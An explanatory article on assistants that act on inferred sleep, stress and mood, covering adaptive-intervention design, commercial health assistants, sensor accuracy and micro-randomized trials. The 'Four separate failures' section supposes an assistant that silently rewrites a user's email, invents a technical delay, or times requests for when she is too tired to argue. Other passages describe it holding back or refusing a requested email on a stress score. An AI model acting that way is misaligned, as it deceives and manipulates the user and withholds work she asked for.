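# Aligning assistants that act on inferred emotional and physiological states

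## What does it mean to act on a person's inferred state?

An inferred state is a system's estimate of how a person slept or feels, based on sensors, behaviour or text rather than stated by the person. Watches and rings measure movement and heartbeats, and software turns the measurements into hours of sleep or a stress score. A chatbot can also estimate how a person feels from the wording of a message. For years, wearables mostly just displayed their estimates to the wearer. AI assistants now receive them too, and an assistant that drafts emails, keeps a calendar and sends notifications can adjust each of these tasks in response. Mobile health researchers have built and tested programs that act on inferred states for over a decade, often to help people move more or stop smoking, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

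Suppose a watch records five hours of sleep and, by nine the next evening, a high stress score. Its owner asks an assistant that can read both numbers to send an angry email to a colleague who missed a deadline, and to fill tomorrow's calendar with meetings she has been putting off. She does not mention being tired.

The assistant could do both. If it acts on the numbers instead, it has roughly three ways to do so. It can prompt her before she asks for anything, for example with a six o'clock notification that mentions the short night and suggests keeping the next morning free. It can change the content or tone of its answer, for example by cutting the sharpest sentence from the email or leaving an hour's gap between meetings. Or it can delay or decline, holding the email until morning or refusing to book anything before ten. It can do any of these openly or silently. If it offers a softer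 draft and gives the short night as its reason, she can turn the draft down. Softening the draft silently would be a hidden adaptation, which is a change based on sensed data that the user does not know the assistant is using.

### The parts of a just-in-time adaptive intervention

A just-in-time adaptive intervention (JITAI) is a program that repeatedly decides, from a person's changing state, whether to offer support and which kind. The usual account of its parts is a framework by Inbal Nahum-Shani and co-authors. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health* (van Genugten, Thong and colleagues, 2025) used this framework as the standard for its review of the field. The framework has six parts, and each has a counterpart in the email example.

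| Part | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision point | A moment at which the system chooses whether and how to act | The moment she asks to send the email; also six o'clock, if the assistant checks her data then |
| Tailoring variable | The information about the person that the choice depends on | Five hours of sleep and a high stress score |
| Intervention options | The actions open to the system, including none | Send as asked; offer a softer draft; offer to hold the email until eight the next morning |
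| Decision rule | The rule that maps the tailoring variable to an action | If sleep is under six hours and stress is above 70 out of 100, offer to hold the email; otherwise send it |
| Proximal outcome | The short-term result that the action aims to change | Whether she has sent something by morning that she regrets |
| Distal outcome | The long-term goal | Better relations with her colleagues after six months |

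Someone has to choose every entry in the right-hand column, and most of the choices could have been different. For example, they could have chosen five and a half hours instead of six, or stress in the next two hours instead of regret.

*Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes MARS, a study of people trying to quit smoking. Its decision points come every two hours while the participant is awake, and its tailoring variable is self-reported stress. At each decision point, the program prompts a low-effort self-regulatory strategy, prompts a more effortful one, or sends nothing. The proximal outcome is whether the person engaged with such strategies in the past hour. The distal outcome is seven consecutive days without smoking by week 12.

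A program against depressive rumination in the review by van Genugten and colleagues is a good example of a fully specified decision rule. Five times a day, it asks whether anything stressful happened in the past three hours. If so, it asks whether the event set off rumination and what kind of event it was. It also uses a survey of daily activities to check that the person is not busy with something like driving or walking. It sends a message or exercise, matched to the kind of event, only if all these conditions hold.

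The program in that review most similar to the watch example is Wellness-4-2, for pregnant women. It combines heart rate from a wireless sensor with four daily self-reports of stress, and sends text messages that reinforce coping skills or mindfulness. Its published description does not specify the decision points.

That gap is fairly typical. Van Genugten and colleagues searched nine databases in August 2023 and found only nine papers, on five programs, that described themselves as JITAIs for mental health. The support offered in them had evidence behind it, mostly from face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy. The rules for when to offer it did not. (The search covered only programs that call themselves JITAIs, so it will have missed some that work the same way under another name.)

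An assistant also differs from these programs in what the user loses when it doesn't act, which the table doesn't show. When the rumination program's conditions aren't met, nothing happens, and the person loses nothing. In the email example, the user has asked for something, so the neutral action is to send the email. A system that holds it back because of a stress score is withdrawing a service, which is more serious than sending an unwanted text about mindfulness.

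### Needing support and being able to use it

Nahum-Shani and co-authors split the tailoring variable into two parts, the person's state of vulnerability or opportunity and their receptivity. Van Genugten and colleagues summarise vulnerability as experiencing adverse health outcomes or engaging in maladaptive behaviour, and give a rise in depressed mood as their example. A vulnerable moment is sometimes a bad time to intervene, for instance when the person is under stress, and the program does better to wait for a state of opportunity, when change is easier. Receptivity is a person's ability and willingness to take in and use support at a given moment. Someone at home with half an hour free may be receptive to an exercise that they would ignore on a train.

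In the email example, short sleep and high stress are at best signs of vulnerability. An opportunity might come at eight the next morning, when she looks over her week. Neither number is enough to tell whether she is receptive at nine in the evening. The high stress score is a reason to offer help, but also a reason to expect that she will not want it.

An assistant can ask people whether they are receptive instead of guessing, though this requires more questions. In *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention*, a two-week proof-of-concept study with older adults affected by cognitive decline, a conversational agent first asked participants a question to detect vulnerability, which the study equates with an opportunity. If a participant answered "no", the agent asked whether they felt able and willing to do a suggested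 activity later that day. It made the suggestion, such as a 30-minute walk, only if they said yes. In the evening, the agent asked whether they had done the activity, and their answer was the proximal outcome.

A program that doesn't consider whether a person is receptive to help can easily pick the wrong moments. *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* raises the possibility that a fixed distress cutoff picked moments when participants were distressed but saw no reason to seek support. A separate question about the need for support may have captured receptivity instead. The study also suggests that the right moment depends on the kind of help. A breathing exercise might suit acute distress, while a prompt to contact a friend might work only when the person feels ready to act on it. Few mental health programs currently take receptivity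 into account.

### What current assistants do with health data

Consumer products now do much of this, usually without using these terms. OpenAI opened health data to its chatbot for US adults in July 2026. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company had first tried a separate health space, but more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside it. So ChatGPT can now draw on connected records, sleep and activity in ordinary conversations. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for weekend plans with the family, and ChatGPT suggests lower-impact activities because of a recent injury. This is the second route from the email example, a change in content, and it looks plainly useful here.

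How much the user notices depends on a setting. At launch, ChatGPT asked permission by default before using health data in a reply. According to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from later in 2026, new health connections since September follow the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default, though users can still choose "Always ask". The new default may make adaptation harder to notice. Somebody who connected Apple Health (the iPhone's store of health data) to ask about a lab result may not expect last night's sleep to affect the reply to an unrelated request, and may get no prompt to remind them.

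ChatGPT can also start the exchange by sending "proactive updates", which the same help page says may happen when new medical records arrive or when it detects a new trend in Apple Health data. The page describes no case in which ChatGPT delays or refuses a request because of a user's sleep or stress. The closest example is a privacy check, in which ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before it shares health information through another connected service.

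ChatGPT Health reached Android phones in November 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same update let OpenAI's dots use connected health data for reminders and suggestions. Dots are assistants that take on continuing tasks and "find ways to help before you ask", according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. They can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that this background work is read-only. On this account, a dot could detect a run of short nights and suggest a lighter morning, but it could not clear the calendar between conversations. A dot with access to sleep data, email and a calendar has nearly everything the example needs.

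Google's coach comes closer to acting without being asked, at least as Google presents it. The Fitbit app is now the Google Health app, and its coach runs on Google's Gemini models. In May 2026 Google described a redesigned Today tab as the home for the coach's "timely insights and nudges", which draw on sleep, fitness, nutrition, menstrual cycle, location, weather and medical records. The coach also changes its own plans, and Google's *Introducing the new personal health coach powered by Gemini* lists a poor night's sleep and a busy schedule among the reasons. During the preview period, Google's *Personal health coach built with Gemini* explained that the coach automatically saves what users tell it as Coach Notes, which shape later advice.

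In May 2026 WHOOP, which sells a fitness band, announced Proactive Check-Ins, recommendations that appear without any input from the user. For example, WHOOP might advise someone to put sleep first before an important event. Its slogan for this approach is guidance that "anticipates, not just responds". The memory behind the feature has a category for mood. Users can see, edit or delete the context behind a piece of advice, or turn the memory off. In JITAI terms, WHOOP shows people some of their tailoring variables, which makes hidden adaptation harder.

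Of these products, Oura Advisor, the assistant for a sensor ring, comes closest to only answering questions. It combines health-sensing algorithms with a large language model and can draw on medical records if the user connects them, according to Oura's statement on the website of CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare. Advisor does check in with users, but they set how often. Oura says they can also choose its tone, "conversational" or "direct", whereas an assistant could instead infer from a stress score that the user needs a gentler tone that day.

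### Four separate failures

In AI research, alignment is the problem of getting a system to do what the people it serves actually want. An assistant that acts on inferred states can fail at this in at least four ways, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

The estimate may be wrong. The user may have taken her watch off at five in the morning to charge it and slept on until seven, or an exciting football match may have raised her stress score. OpenAI also warns that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and that some proprietary scores may not transfer from other apps. An assistant might then receive the sleep record without the watch's stress score and have to guess at stress from the email. Error rates differ a good deal between detectors of sleep, stress and mood.

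The rule may be wrong even if the estimate is right. She did sleep five hours and is stressed, but she may write sensible emails when tired, or an unsent email may keep her awake and make the next night worse. No improvement to the watch would show this. Testing the rule requires comparing, over many evenings, what happens when the assistant offers to hold the email and when it doesn't. The mental health programs had the least evidence for this part of the design.

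Suppose next that the estimate is right and that holding the email reliably lowers her stress within two hours, as the rule intends. The assistant has still failed if lower stress was not what she wanted. She may want her colleague to know that she is angry, and may think that is worth an unpleasant evening. Health programs largely avoid this problem through enrolment. Someone who joins a study to quit smoking has accepted the distal outcome in advance, and can leave. A person who connects a watch to a general assistant has agreed to share data, which is much less than agreeing that the assistant should keep her calm. The company also has its own goals, such as frequent use, and a rule tuned to those goals could be mistaken for one meant to help her.

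The last failure concerns the means. Suppose she agrees with the goal and would be glad in the morning that the email never went out. The assistant could offer to wait and give its reason. It could also blunt her sentences without telling her, invent a technical delay, or save its suggestion for the hour when her sleep data indicate that she is too tired to argue. The estimate, the rule and the outcome can be identical in all four cases, but she would probably reject the last three methods if she learned how they worked. A more accurate watch would not help here, because it would only let the assistant identify more precisely when she is easiest to persuade.

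## How accurately can sleep, stress and mood be inferred?

The woman with the angry email has a watch that shows five hours of sleep and a high stress score. The sleep figure deserves much more trust than the stress score. It is a reasonable estimate, though it could easily be off by an hour on any one night. The stress score reflects something real in her body, but in a large recent study of students, such scores had almost no relation to how stressed the students said they felt. Mood is even harder to infer, because no instrument measures it and researchers mostly have to ask people how they feel.

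### Sleep

Sleep has an accepted reference standard, polysomnography. A person spends the night in a laboratory while electrodes record brain activity, eye movements and muscle tone, and a technician then labels every 30 seconds of the recording as wakefulness or a stage of sleep. A watch instead estimates sleep from movement, measured by an accelerometer, and pulse, measured by a light sensor.

*A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* (Schyvens, Peters and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in 62 adults, who each spent one night at Antwerp University Hospital wearing two to four devices along with the electrodes. In the table, a positive error means the device reported too much sleep. Kappa measures how well the device and the technician agreed on sleep stages beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

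| Device | Nights | Average error in total sleep | Range of about 95% of errors | Share of wakefulness detected | Kappa for stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitbit Sense | 37 | +6 min | −125 to +137 min | 49% | 0.42 |
| Fitbit Charge 5 | 39 | +11 min | −70 to +93 min | 48% | 0.41 |
| Apple Watch Series 8 | 20 | +20 min | −38 to +78 min | 52% | 0.53 |
| Whoop 4.0 | 40 | +24 min | −101 to +150 min | 40% | 0.37 |
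| Garmin Vivosmart 4 | 25 | +38 min | −83 to +160 min | 29% | 0.21 |
| Withings Scanwatch | 41 | +40 min | −93 to +172 min | 31% | 0.22 |

All six devices overestimated total sleep on average because they often mistook wakefulness for sleep. They correctly labelled more than 90% of the time people were asleep, but at best about half of the time people were awake (see the wakefulness column). Someone who lies awake but still produces much the same movement signal as a sleeper. This bias is a problem for an assistant because it most needs to detect bad nights in people who lie awake.

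The average errors look small, but an assistant that acts on last night's sleep depends on the error for one night. Suppose an Apple Watch shows five hours. If its errors follow the pattern in the table, the wearer probably slept between 3 hours 40 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, so a rule that applies below six hours would be right to apply. The Fitbit Sense had the smallest average error of all, yet the same reading from it would fit anything from 2 hours 45 minutes to just over seven hours. (These ranges are rough. The participants slept about seven hours on average, some had suspected sleep apnoea, and the Apple figures come from only 20 nights.)

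Wearables are less accurate at identifying sleep stages. The Apple Watch labelled 48% of deep sleep as light sleep, and the Garmin recognised only a third of REM (rapid eye movement) sleep. On average, the Whoop overestimated deep sleep by 31 minutes and the Apple Watch underestimated it by 25, so two people who slept identically could get figures nearly an hour apart. The ranking of devices also varies between studies. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* describes a 2023 study of 75 people in which the Apple Watch 8 agreed less well with laboratory measurements than a Pixel Watch, a Galaxy Watch and a newer Fitbit did. An assistant therefore has little reason to mention one night's "low deep sleep". A run of short nights is better evidence because random errors partly cancel out, although a device's constant bias remains.

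Sleep data can also be incomplete. Schyvens and colleagues had staff charge and sync every device, but still lost all or part of the night's data for 18 of 43 Garmin wearers and 15 of 35 Apple Watch wearers. An assistant could easily mistake such a gap for a short night's sleep.

### How heartbeats become a stress score

When a person faces a demand, their heart speeds up, their breathing changes, and their heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between heartbeats, usually falls. Stress detectors infer stress from these changes. One example is the cStress algorithm (Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues, 2015), whose design is public, unlike that of most commercial scores.

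*Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* (Hojjatinia, Daly and colleagues, 2021) describes how software estimates stress from a chest band that records the heart's electrical activity and the movement of the chest. For each minute, the software computes features such as the average gap between heartbeats and the ratio of time spent breathing in to time spent breathing out. A model trained on laboratory recordings of 21 people then turns these features into a probability that the wearer is stressed in that minute.

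Exercise has similar effects on the heart and lungs, so cStress gives no score for any minute in which the band's accelerometer registers physical activity. This prevents many false alarms but leaves gaps in the record. Hojjatinia and colleagues applied cStress to 45 smokers who were about to quit and had agreed to wear the sensors for up to 16 hours a day. Over three days they obtained an average of about 12 hours of scores per person, out of a possible 48. Some of the missing hours were due to physical activity, and the rest to loose sensors, flat batteries and people not wearing the band. The movement check doesn't prevent false alarms caused by excitement, because an excited person can have a racing heart while sitting still.

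In a laboratory test on 26 new people, cStress detected 89% of periods of stress and raised false alarms in 5% of periods without stress. In a week of ordinary life with 20 people, it matched their self-reports 72% of the time. The 72% is hard to judge without knowing how often people reported stress. If they reported it 28% of the time, a detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 72%.

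### Does a detector work on new people?

In *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had 35 students wear several devices at the same time. The students rested for ten minutes, then counted backwards in sevens, sat through sudden loud noises and held their hands in ice water. The researchers scored their models by AUROC, which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen stressful minute a higher score than a randomly chosen restful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

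A model trained on heart data from a Garmin running watch, using all but one of the students and tested on the one left out, reached a median score of 0.96 for the counting task. The median fell to 0.73 when all three stressors counted as stress. An older model, built from other people's data on other devices, did about as well on data from the same watch (0.97 and 0.75). The models therefore worked well on new people here, at least for a task like the one in the training data, but had much more trouble with different kinds of stress.

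A model can also become less accurate on new hardware. With an Empatica wristband, which adds skin conductance to the heart data, a model trained within the study reached 0.95 on the counting task, but the older model scored only 0.72. For a quarter of the students, the older model scored 0.40 or lower, which is worse than guessing. In *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Physiological Stress Detection Models*, Mishra, Sen and colleagues (2020) listed "a near-total lack of reproducibility across studies" among the field's problems. The 2025 results are better than that, but they come from students at one university doing set tasks in a laboratory. The models also adjusted the heart data to each student's range, so a new user would have to wear the watch for a while before the scores were very informative.

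### What stress scores measure in daily life

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) is by far the largest test outside the laboratory. Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) means asking people short questions about the present moment during their daily lives. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days. Four times a day they rated statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each answer with the watch's readings from the surrounding half hour.

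Garmin's stress score runs from 0 to 100. Among the 730 students with enough data on stress, each extra point of self-reported stress was associated with a Garmin score half a point higher. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" corresponded to a rise of about three points on average. By comparison, the score was 19 points higher at the midday survey than at the morning one. The standardized link between felt and measured stress within a person was 0.026, where 1 would be a perfect match. This link varied a lot between students, and the fitted model implies that for about a third of them, the score tended to fall slightly when they felt more stressed.

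The results were better for the other two states, tiredness and sleep. The link between tiredness and Garmin's "body battery", a score for the body's energy reserves, was −0.082 (negative as expected, since tired people should have less energy left). For sleep, the link was 0.26, and each extra point of self-rated sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep.

The stress result doesn't prove that the watch is useless. The study excluded students with moderate to high depression, and average reported stress was only 2.4 out of 7, which leaves little variation for any sensor to match. Asking a single question is also a crude way to measure stress. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, a 2025 study of the same Garmin score, concluded that it does indicate mental stress, although plain heart rate did so better. But Siepe and colleagues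 tried 15 ways of lining up the watch data with the answers, and the link was tiny in all of them. An assistant that softened an email because this score was high would be acting on almost no evidence of how the user feels.

### Why the body and the person can disagree

Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations, and in two of them the watch's reading and the person's report are both accurate. One is that the sensors pick up arousal, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. A good first date and a bad job interview may produce similar heartbeat data. The other is that "stress" can mean a bodily response or a feeling, and often one occurs without the other. The study cites earlier work in which the same Garmin model showed raised heart rate and stress scores after a vaccination, even in people who noticed no side effects.

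Measurement error probably contributes too. Garmin's formula is secret, and more than half of the readings fell between 0 and 25, the "resting" band, with an unusually large number at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues speculate that the company may want to avoid telling customers too often that they are stressed. One of the researchers told Universiteit Leiden (2025) that the watch data is "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

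This matters for what counts as ground truth, the answer researchers treat as correct when they score a detector. Amin and colleagues counted a minute as stressful if the student was doing a stressful task, whatever the student felt. Siepe and colleagues compared the watch's readings with what students reported. A detector can do very well by the first standard and fail by the second, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which standard was used. For the angry email, the assistant needs to know how the woman feels and what she wants, and her own account is better evidence of both than her heartbeat is. If the aim were to detect strain she has not felt, the watch might provide better evidence than her account.

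### Mood, and what language models can add

Mood is measured almost entirely by self-report, and people don't always answer. King, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Understanding of Receptivity and Affect in EMAs*, sent 45 healthy adults ten surveys a day for ten days while sensors recorded heart activity, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. The researchers had to use models to estimate mood when participants didn't reply. They found that people were more likely to respond when they felt good, and that sending surveys when the sensor data suggested a person was likely to answer would lower reported negative affect (unpleasant feelings such as worry or irritability) by 0.29 standard deviations. A mood detector trained on such answers would have too few examples of the bad moments an assistant most needs to recognise.

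Language models can work from a summary of sensor data or from what the user writes. The evidence on sensor data isn't very encouraging. Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) review earlier work in *MEM-STRESS* and call language models' accuracy in interpreting passive sensor data for mental health "modest". To work around this, their own stress-support chatbot uses ordinary code to compare each of about 160 daily measurements from an Oura ring with the person's past average. The code writes each difference as a plain sentence, treating changes under 5% as stable, and a language model then drafts a cautious interpretation. The chatbot is also instructed to put the user's account first when it conflicts with the data. Users rate their feelings before each chat, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess their mood at the start.

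Text has a different weakness, which is that its tone may not match the writer's mood. Someone may write an angry email calmly, to make a point, and on another evening feel miserable and write three polite lines. A model could therefore label every angry email correctly and still misjudge how the writers felt. A fair test would compare the model's guess with the writer's own rating from the same few minutes. If other readers supply the correct answers, the test measures how the text comes across. The MEM-STRESS study collected both a written reflection and the writer's own ratings in its sessions, which is the kind of data a fair test would need.

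### Most alarms would be false, and many true ones unwanted

Even a fairly good detector raises mostly false alarms when the state it looks for is uncommon. Take a stress detector with a sensitivity of 0.8, so that it catches 80% of stressed moments, and a specificity of 0.8, so that it stays silent in 80% of the others. Suppose the user is really stressed in 10% of moments. In 1,000 moments, 100 are stressful and the detector catches 80 of them. The other 900 are not, and it raises an alarm in 180 of those. The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, is

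80 / (80 + 180) ≈ 31%.

Even at 80% accuracy, more than two in three alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 20 of the 740 moments without one are stressful. With cStress's laboratory figures in place of 0.8, the share of correct alarms would rise to about 66%, but cStress performed clearly worse in daily life. A stricter cutoff would reduce false alarms but miss more real stress. The right balance depends on what the assistant does when the alarm goes off.

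A correct alarm may still not be worth acting on. In *Wearable Meets LLM for Stress Management* (Neupane, Dongre and colleagues, 2025), two of the researchers, both PhD students who rated their own stress as high, wore Samsung watches for 22 days. When the watch detected a bodily sign of stress, an app prompted them to describe what was going on, and they could then ask a chatbot for help. They logged 98 events, of which 43 were negative, 30 neutral and 25 positive. They wanted the chatbot's help with 22 of these events.

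Under half of the logged events were unpleasant, and about one in five seemed worth an intervention. The researchers sought help for fewer than half of the negative events. They did not seek it for rushing to catch a flight or feeling hungry, for example, and sought it only sometimes for "coding issues". If they also dismissed some prompts outright, as the app allowed, the share of all alarms worth acting on was even lower.

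The sample was very small, just two people who had designed the study, and they used the chatbot quite differently. One used it soon after an event and sought help 16 times. The other mostly waited until the end of the day and sought help 6 times, perhaps because many problems had passed by then. The direction of the result still makes sense, because an assistant needs to know what the stress is about to know whether help is welcome, and heart rate doesn't contain that information.

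### Telling people how they slept can change how they feel

Besides acting on its estimate, an assistant can share it with the user. Several experiments suggest that being told an estimate can itself affect people, even when the estimate is made up.

In *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, Draganich and Erdal (2014) asked 164 participants across two studies how well they had slept, then randomly assigned them to receive false feedback about their sleep or to a control condition. According to PsyPost, the experimenters first gave the students a short lesson, telling them that adults spend 20% to 25% of their sleep in REM and that people who get less than 20% do worse on tests of learning and memory. They then told the "above average" group that REM had made up 28.7% of their night. In a summary quoted in The Psychologist, the researchers reported that performance rose when the feedback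 indicated good sleep and fell when it indicated poor sleep.

The PsyPost article says the study has "many holes." One worry is that the lesson told students how their scores ought to turn out, so some may have tried to match that expectation. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and the effect on test performance is best treated as suggestive.

The evidence on how people feel is a little stronger, at least for people who already sleep badly. According to Massive Science, Christina Semler and Allison Harvey reported in 2005 that telling people with insomnia they had slept poorly was enough to produce daytime impairments. Gavriloff and co-authors tested a setup closer to a modern wearable in *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018). They gave 63 people with insomnia a movement-sensing watch and randomly assigned them to good or bad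 false feedback about their sleep, given at their usual time of getting up. The feedback biased how participants described their daytime symptoms.

Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers a false sleep score, either good or poor, and told them it reflected their usual sleep. The poor score did not make their minds race more at bedtime or change how they rated their sleep. This doesn't contradict the insomnia studies, because the people and outcomes were different and a pilot study of this size could miss a small effect. But it suggests that one bad score does little harm to someone who sleeps well.

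Feedback can also reassure people. The Psychologist mentions an older study in which people with insomnia became less anxious about sleep after a real recording showed that they overestimated how long they took to fall asleep. A consumer watch could reassure people in the same way, but sometimes wrongly, because it tends to count lying still as sleep.

A morning message such as "you slept badly, so take it easy today" is therefore itself an intervention, and possibly a harmful one for someone with insomnia. It also weakens the best check on the watch's estimate, which is the user's own report of how she feels. If she has just read that she slept badly, her answer may partly repeat the message. The assistant would learn more by asking first and showing the score afterwards.

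## How does a micro-randomized trial work?

To test a rule like the one in the angry-email example, researchers need similar evenings with and without the assistant's offer to hold the email. A micro-randomized trial (MRT) produces both by randomizing whether the software acts at each decision point. One person may be randomized hundreds of times in a few weeks.

### Why randomizing each person once is not enough

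In an ordinary randomized trial, researchers assign each participant once, at the start, to the program or a control group, and compare the groups at the end. This is a good way to learn whether the program as a whole helps. It can also show which people benefit most, based on characteristics settled before the trial, such as age.

A trial that randomizes people only once, at the start, gives almost no guidance on when to act. Suppose 100 people use an assistant that offers to hold emails whenever stress is high, another 100 use one that never does, and after six months the people who got offers have better relations with their colleagues. Offers after short nights may have done all the good and offers after normal nights slight harm, but the trial can't show this because people in that group received both. Comparing the group's evenings with and without an offer would be misleading, because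 the assistant made its offers on stressful evenings and the others were calmer to begin with. *Micro-Randomized Trials*, the 2015 paper in which Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues set out the MRT, warns that randomizing people at the start gives no protection against this kind of bias.

If a new random draw alone determines whether each stressful evening includes an offer, evenings with and without one will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured. The design also needs fewer participants, because researchers can compare each person with herself at other moments as well as with other people.

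### The first HeartSteps trial, step by step

HeartSteps was a phone app with a wristband step counter, designed to get sedentary adults walking. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains the method using data from 37 participants in the app's first trial, which lasted 42 days. One part of the app sent short activity suggestions tailored to the weather, the time of day and the person's location.

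The team first chose the decision points. They had planned one for every waking minute, but earlier data from working adults showed that step counts varied most around the two commutes, lunch, mid-afternoon and after dinner. A suggestion has more room to make a difference at those times, so the team settled on five decision points a day, or 210 per person over 42 days, and let each participant choose the exact hours.

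A person also has to be available. The app sent nothing if the phone's sensors indicated that she might be driving, if she was walking or had stopped less than 90 seconds before, or if she had switched suggestions off for a few hours. Researchers leave these moments out of the comparison because the app would not have sent a suggestion either way, so the trial provides no evidence about them. This includes bus rides, because a phone's sensors give similar readings for passengers and drivers.

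At every other decision point the app made its draw. It had a 30% chance of suggesting a walk of two to five minutes, a 30% chance of suggesting a minute or two of movement to break up sitting, and a 40% chance of sending nothing. These numbers came out of a pilot. The team wanted people to get about two suggestions a day, to avoid annoying them, but found that people missed roughly one a day because the phone was in a bag or a coat pocket. They therefore raised the average to three. (This also means that the trial measured the effect of sending a suggestion, whether or not anyone read it.)

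The proximal outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The length of this window matters because a poor choice can hide the effect of a message that works. The team thought 5 or even 15 minutes would be too short for people to act on a suggestion. Over an hour, the effect of standing up to stretch would be lost among the steps people take for other reasons.

The app also recorded possible moderators at each decision point, such as location, weather and the number of days the person had been in the study. A moderator that clearly changes the effect could become a tailoring variable in the finished program.

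Averaged over the six weeks, sending a suggestion raised the step count in the next half hour by about 14%, or roughly 35 steps on top of 253. This average is uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 31%. The change over time is clearer. A suggestion raised the count by about 66% on the first day, but by only 16% by the middle of the study. Qian and colleagues fitted a straight line to this decline, and it reaches zero at around day 28. If the line is accurate, suggestions in the last two weeks made people walk less, but that may only be a result of fitting a straight line.

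The effect of walking suggestions also seemed to depend on location. It was an estimated 53% at home or at work and 5% anywhere else. That difference was only just statistically significant, and Qian and colleagues treat it as an early indication that the app should not send walking suggestions elsewhere. Because the effect of suggestions faded over time, the next HeartSteps trial used an algorithm that sent fewer to people who had stopped responding.

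### The causal excursion effect

At 12:30 on a given day a participant either gets a suggestion or doesn't, so nobody can observe both step counts. Researchers can still estimate the average difference between them. The quantity they usually report is the causal excursion effect:

β(t, s) = E[ Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s ]

| Symbol | Meaning | In HeartSteps |
|---|---|---|
| t | The decision point | Any of the 210 |
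| Yₜ₊₁ | The proximal outcome that follows it | Steps in the next 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale |
| Āₜ₋₁ | All earlier actions, as the trial's random draws happened to set them | Every suggestion sent or withheld so far |
| 1 and 0 | Acting and not acting at t | Sending a suggestion and sending nothing |
| Iₜ = 1 | The person is available | Not driving, not walking, suggestions switched on |
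| Sₜ = s | The moderator has the value s | For example, the person is at home or at work |
| E | The average over people and over everything else in their history | Includes the weather, unless weather is the moderator |

The vertical bar means "among moments when". So β(t, s) is the average difference in steps between sending a suggestion now and sending nothing, among available people in situation s, when the app has followed the trial's schedule so far. Leaving out Sₜ gives the overall effect at that decision point. The definition also assumes that a message to one participant doesn't affect another, which could fail if two participants were colleagues in the same email quarrel.

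An "excursion" leaves the schedule for a single step, and its effect depends on what the schedule is. Qian and colleagues compare an app that sends a message every other day with one that sends four a day. People with the busier app may have stopped looking at its messages, so one more does nothing, while the same message from the quieter app might still get people to stand up. A company that tests one reminder a day and then releases an assistant that sends ten can't assume that the measured effect will hold.

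Cheng, Bell and Qian (2023) discuss this dependence on the trial's schedule as a weakness in *Efficient and Globally Robust Causal Excursion Effect Estimation*. They argue that researchers design schedules with burden and availability in mind, so the schedule is usually close to one a real program might use. The dependence also gives the estimate a practical interpretation. A positive effect in some situation means that prompting somewhat more often in that situation than the trial did would improve the average outcome, and a negative effect means that prompting less often would. A headline figure like 14% is easy to misread as a comparison between always prompting and never prompting.

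### Weighted and centred least squares

The simplest estimate would subtract the average step count after no suggestion from the average after a suggestion. With a constant probability that works, but it is noisy, because steps depend on so many other things. Researchers reduce the noise by predicting part of the step count from what happened earlier. The standard method, weighted and centred least squares, chooses α and β to make this sum as small as possible over all people and decision points:

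Σ Iₜ × [ Yₜ₊₁ − Zₜα − (Aₜ − p)Sₜβ ]²

Zₜα predicts the person's steps from earlier information Zₜ, such as her steps in the previous half hour. Aₜ is 1 if the app sent a suggestion and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability of sending one, which was 0.6 in HeartSteps. The "centred" term Aₜ − p is therefore 0.4 after a suggestion and −0.6 after none. Sₜ contains a constant and any moderators, and β contains the effects the researchers want to estimate. The weight Iₜ excludes moments when the person was unavailable. If p changes with the person's history, further weights correct for that.

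The method's main advantage is that the prediction Zₜα can be quite wrong without distorting β in a large sample. This matters because a participant's history contains hundreds of variables by the 200th decision point, and nobody knows how they combine to determine how much she walks after lunch. The random draw depends on her history only through the known probability, so errors in the prediction fall evenly on moments with and without a suggestion. In HeartSteps, where p never changed, this would have been true even without centring. Centring becomes essential when the chance of a suggestion depends on the person's state.

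Standard regression methods for repeated measurements can give a biased estimate of a suggestion's effect, however many people take part, if they include a variable that earlier suggestions may have influenced. One such variable is how much someone walked in the last half hour, which is often the best predictor of how much she will walk in the next. Klasnja and colleagues recommended the standard methods in 2015 but told researchers to leave such variables out. Researchers can include them if they use weighted and centred least squares.

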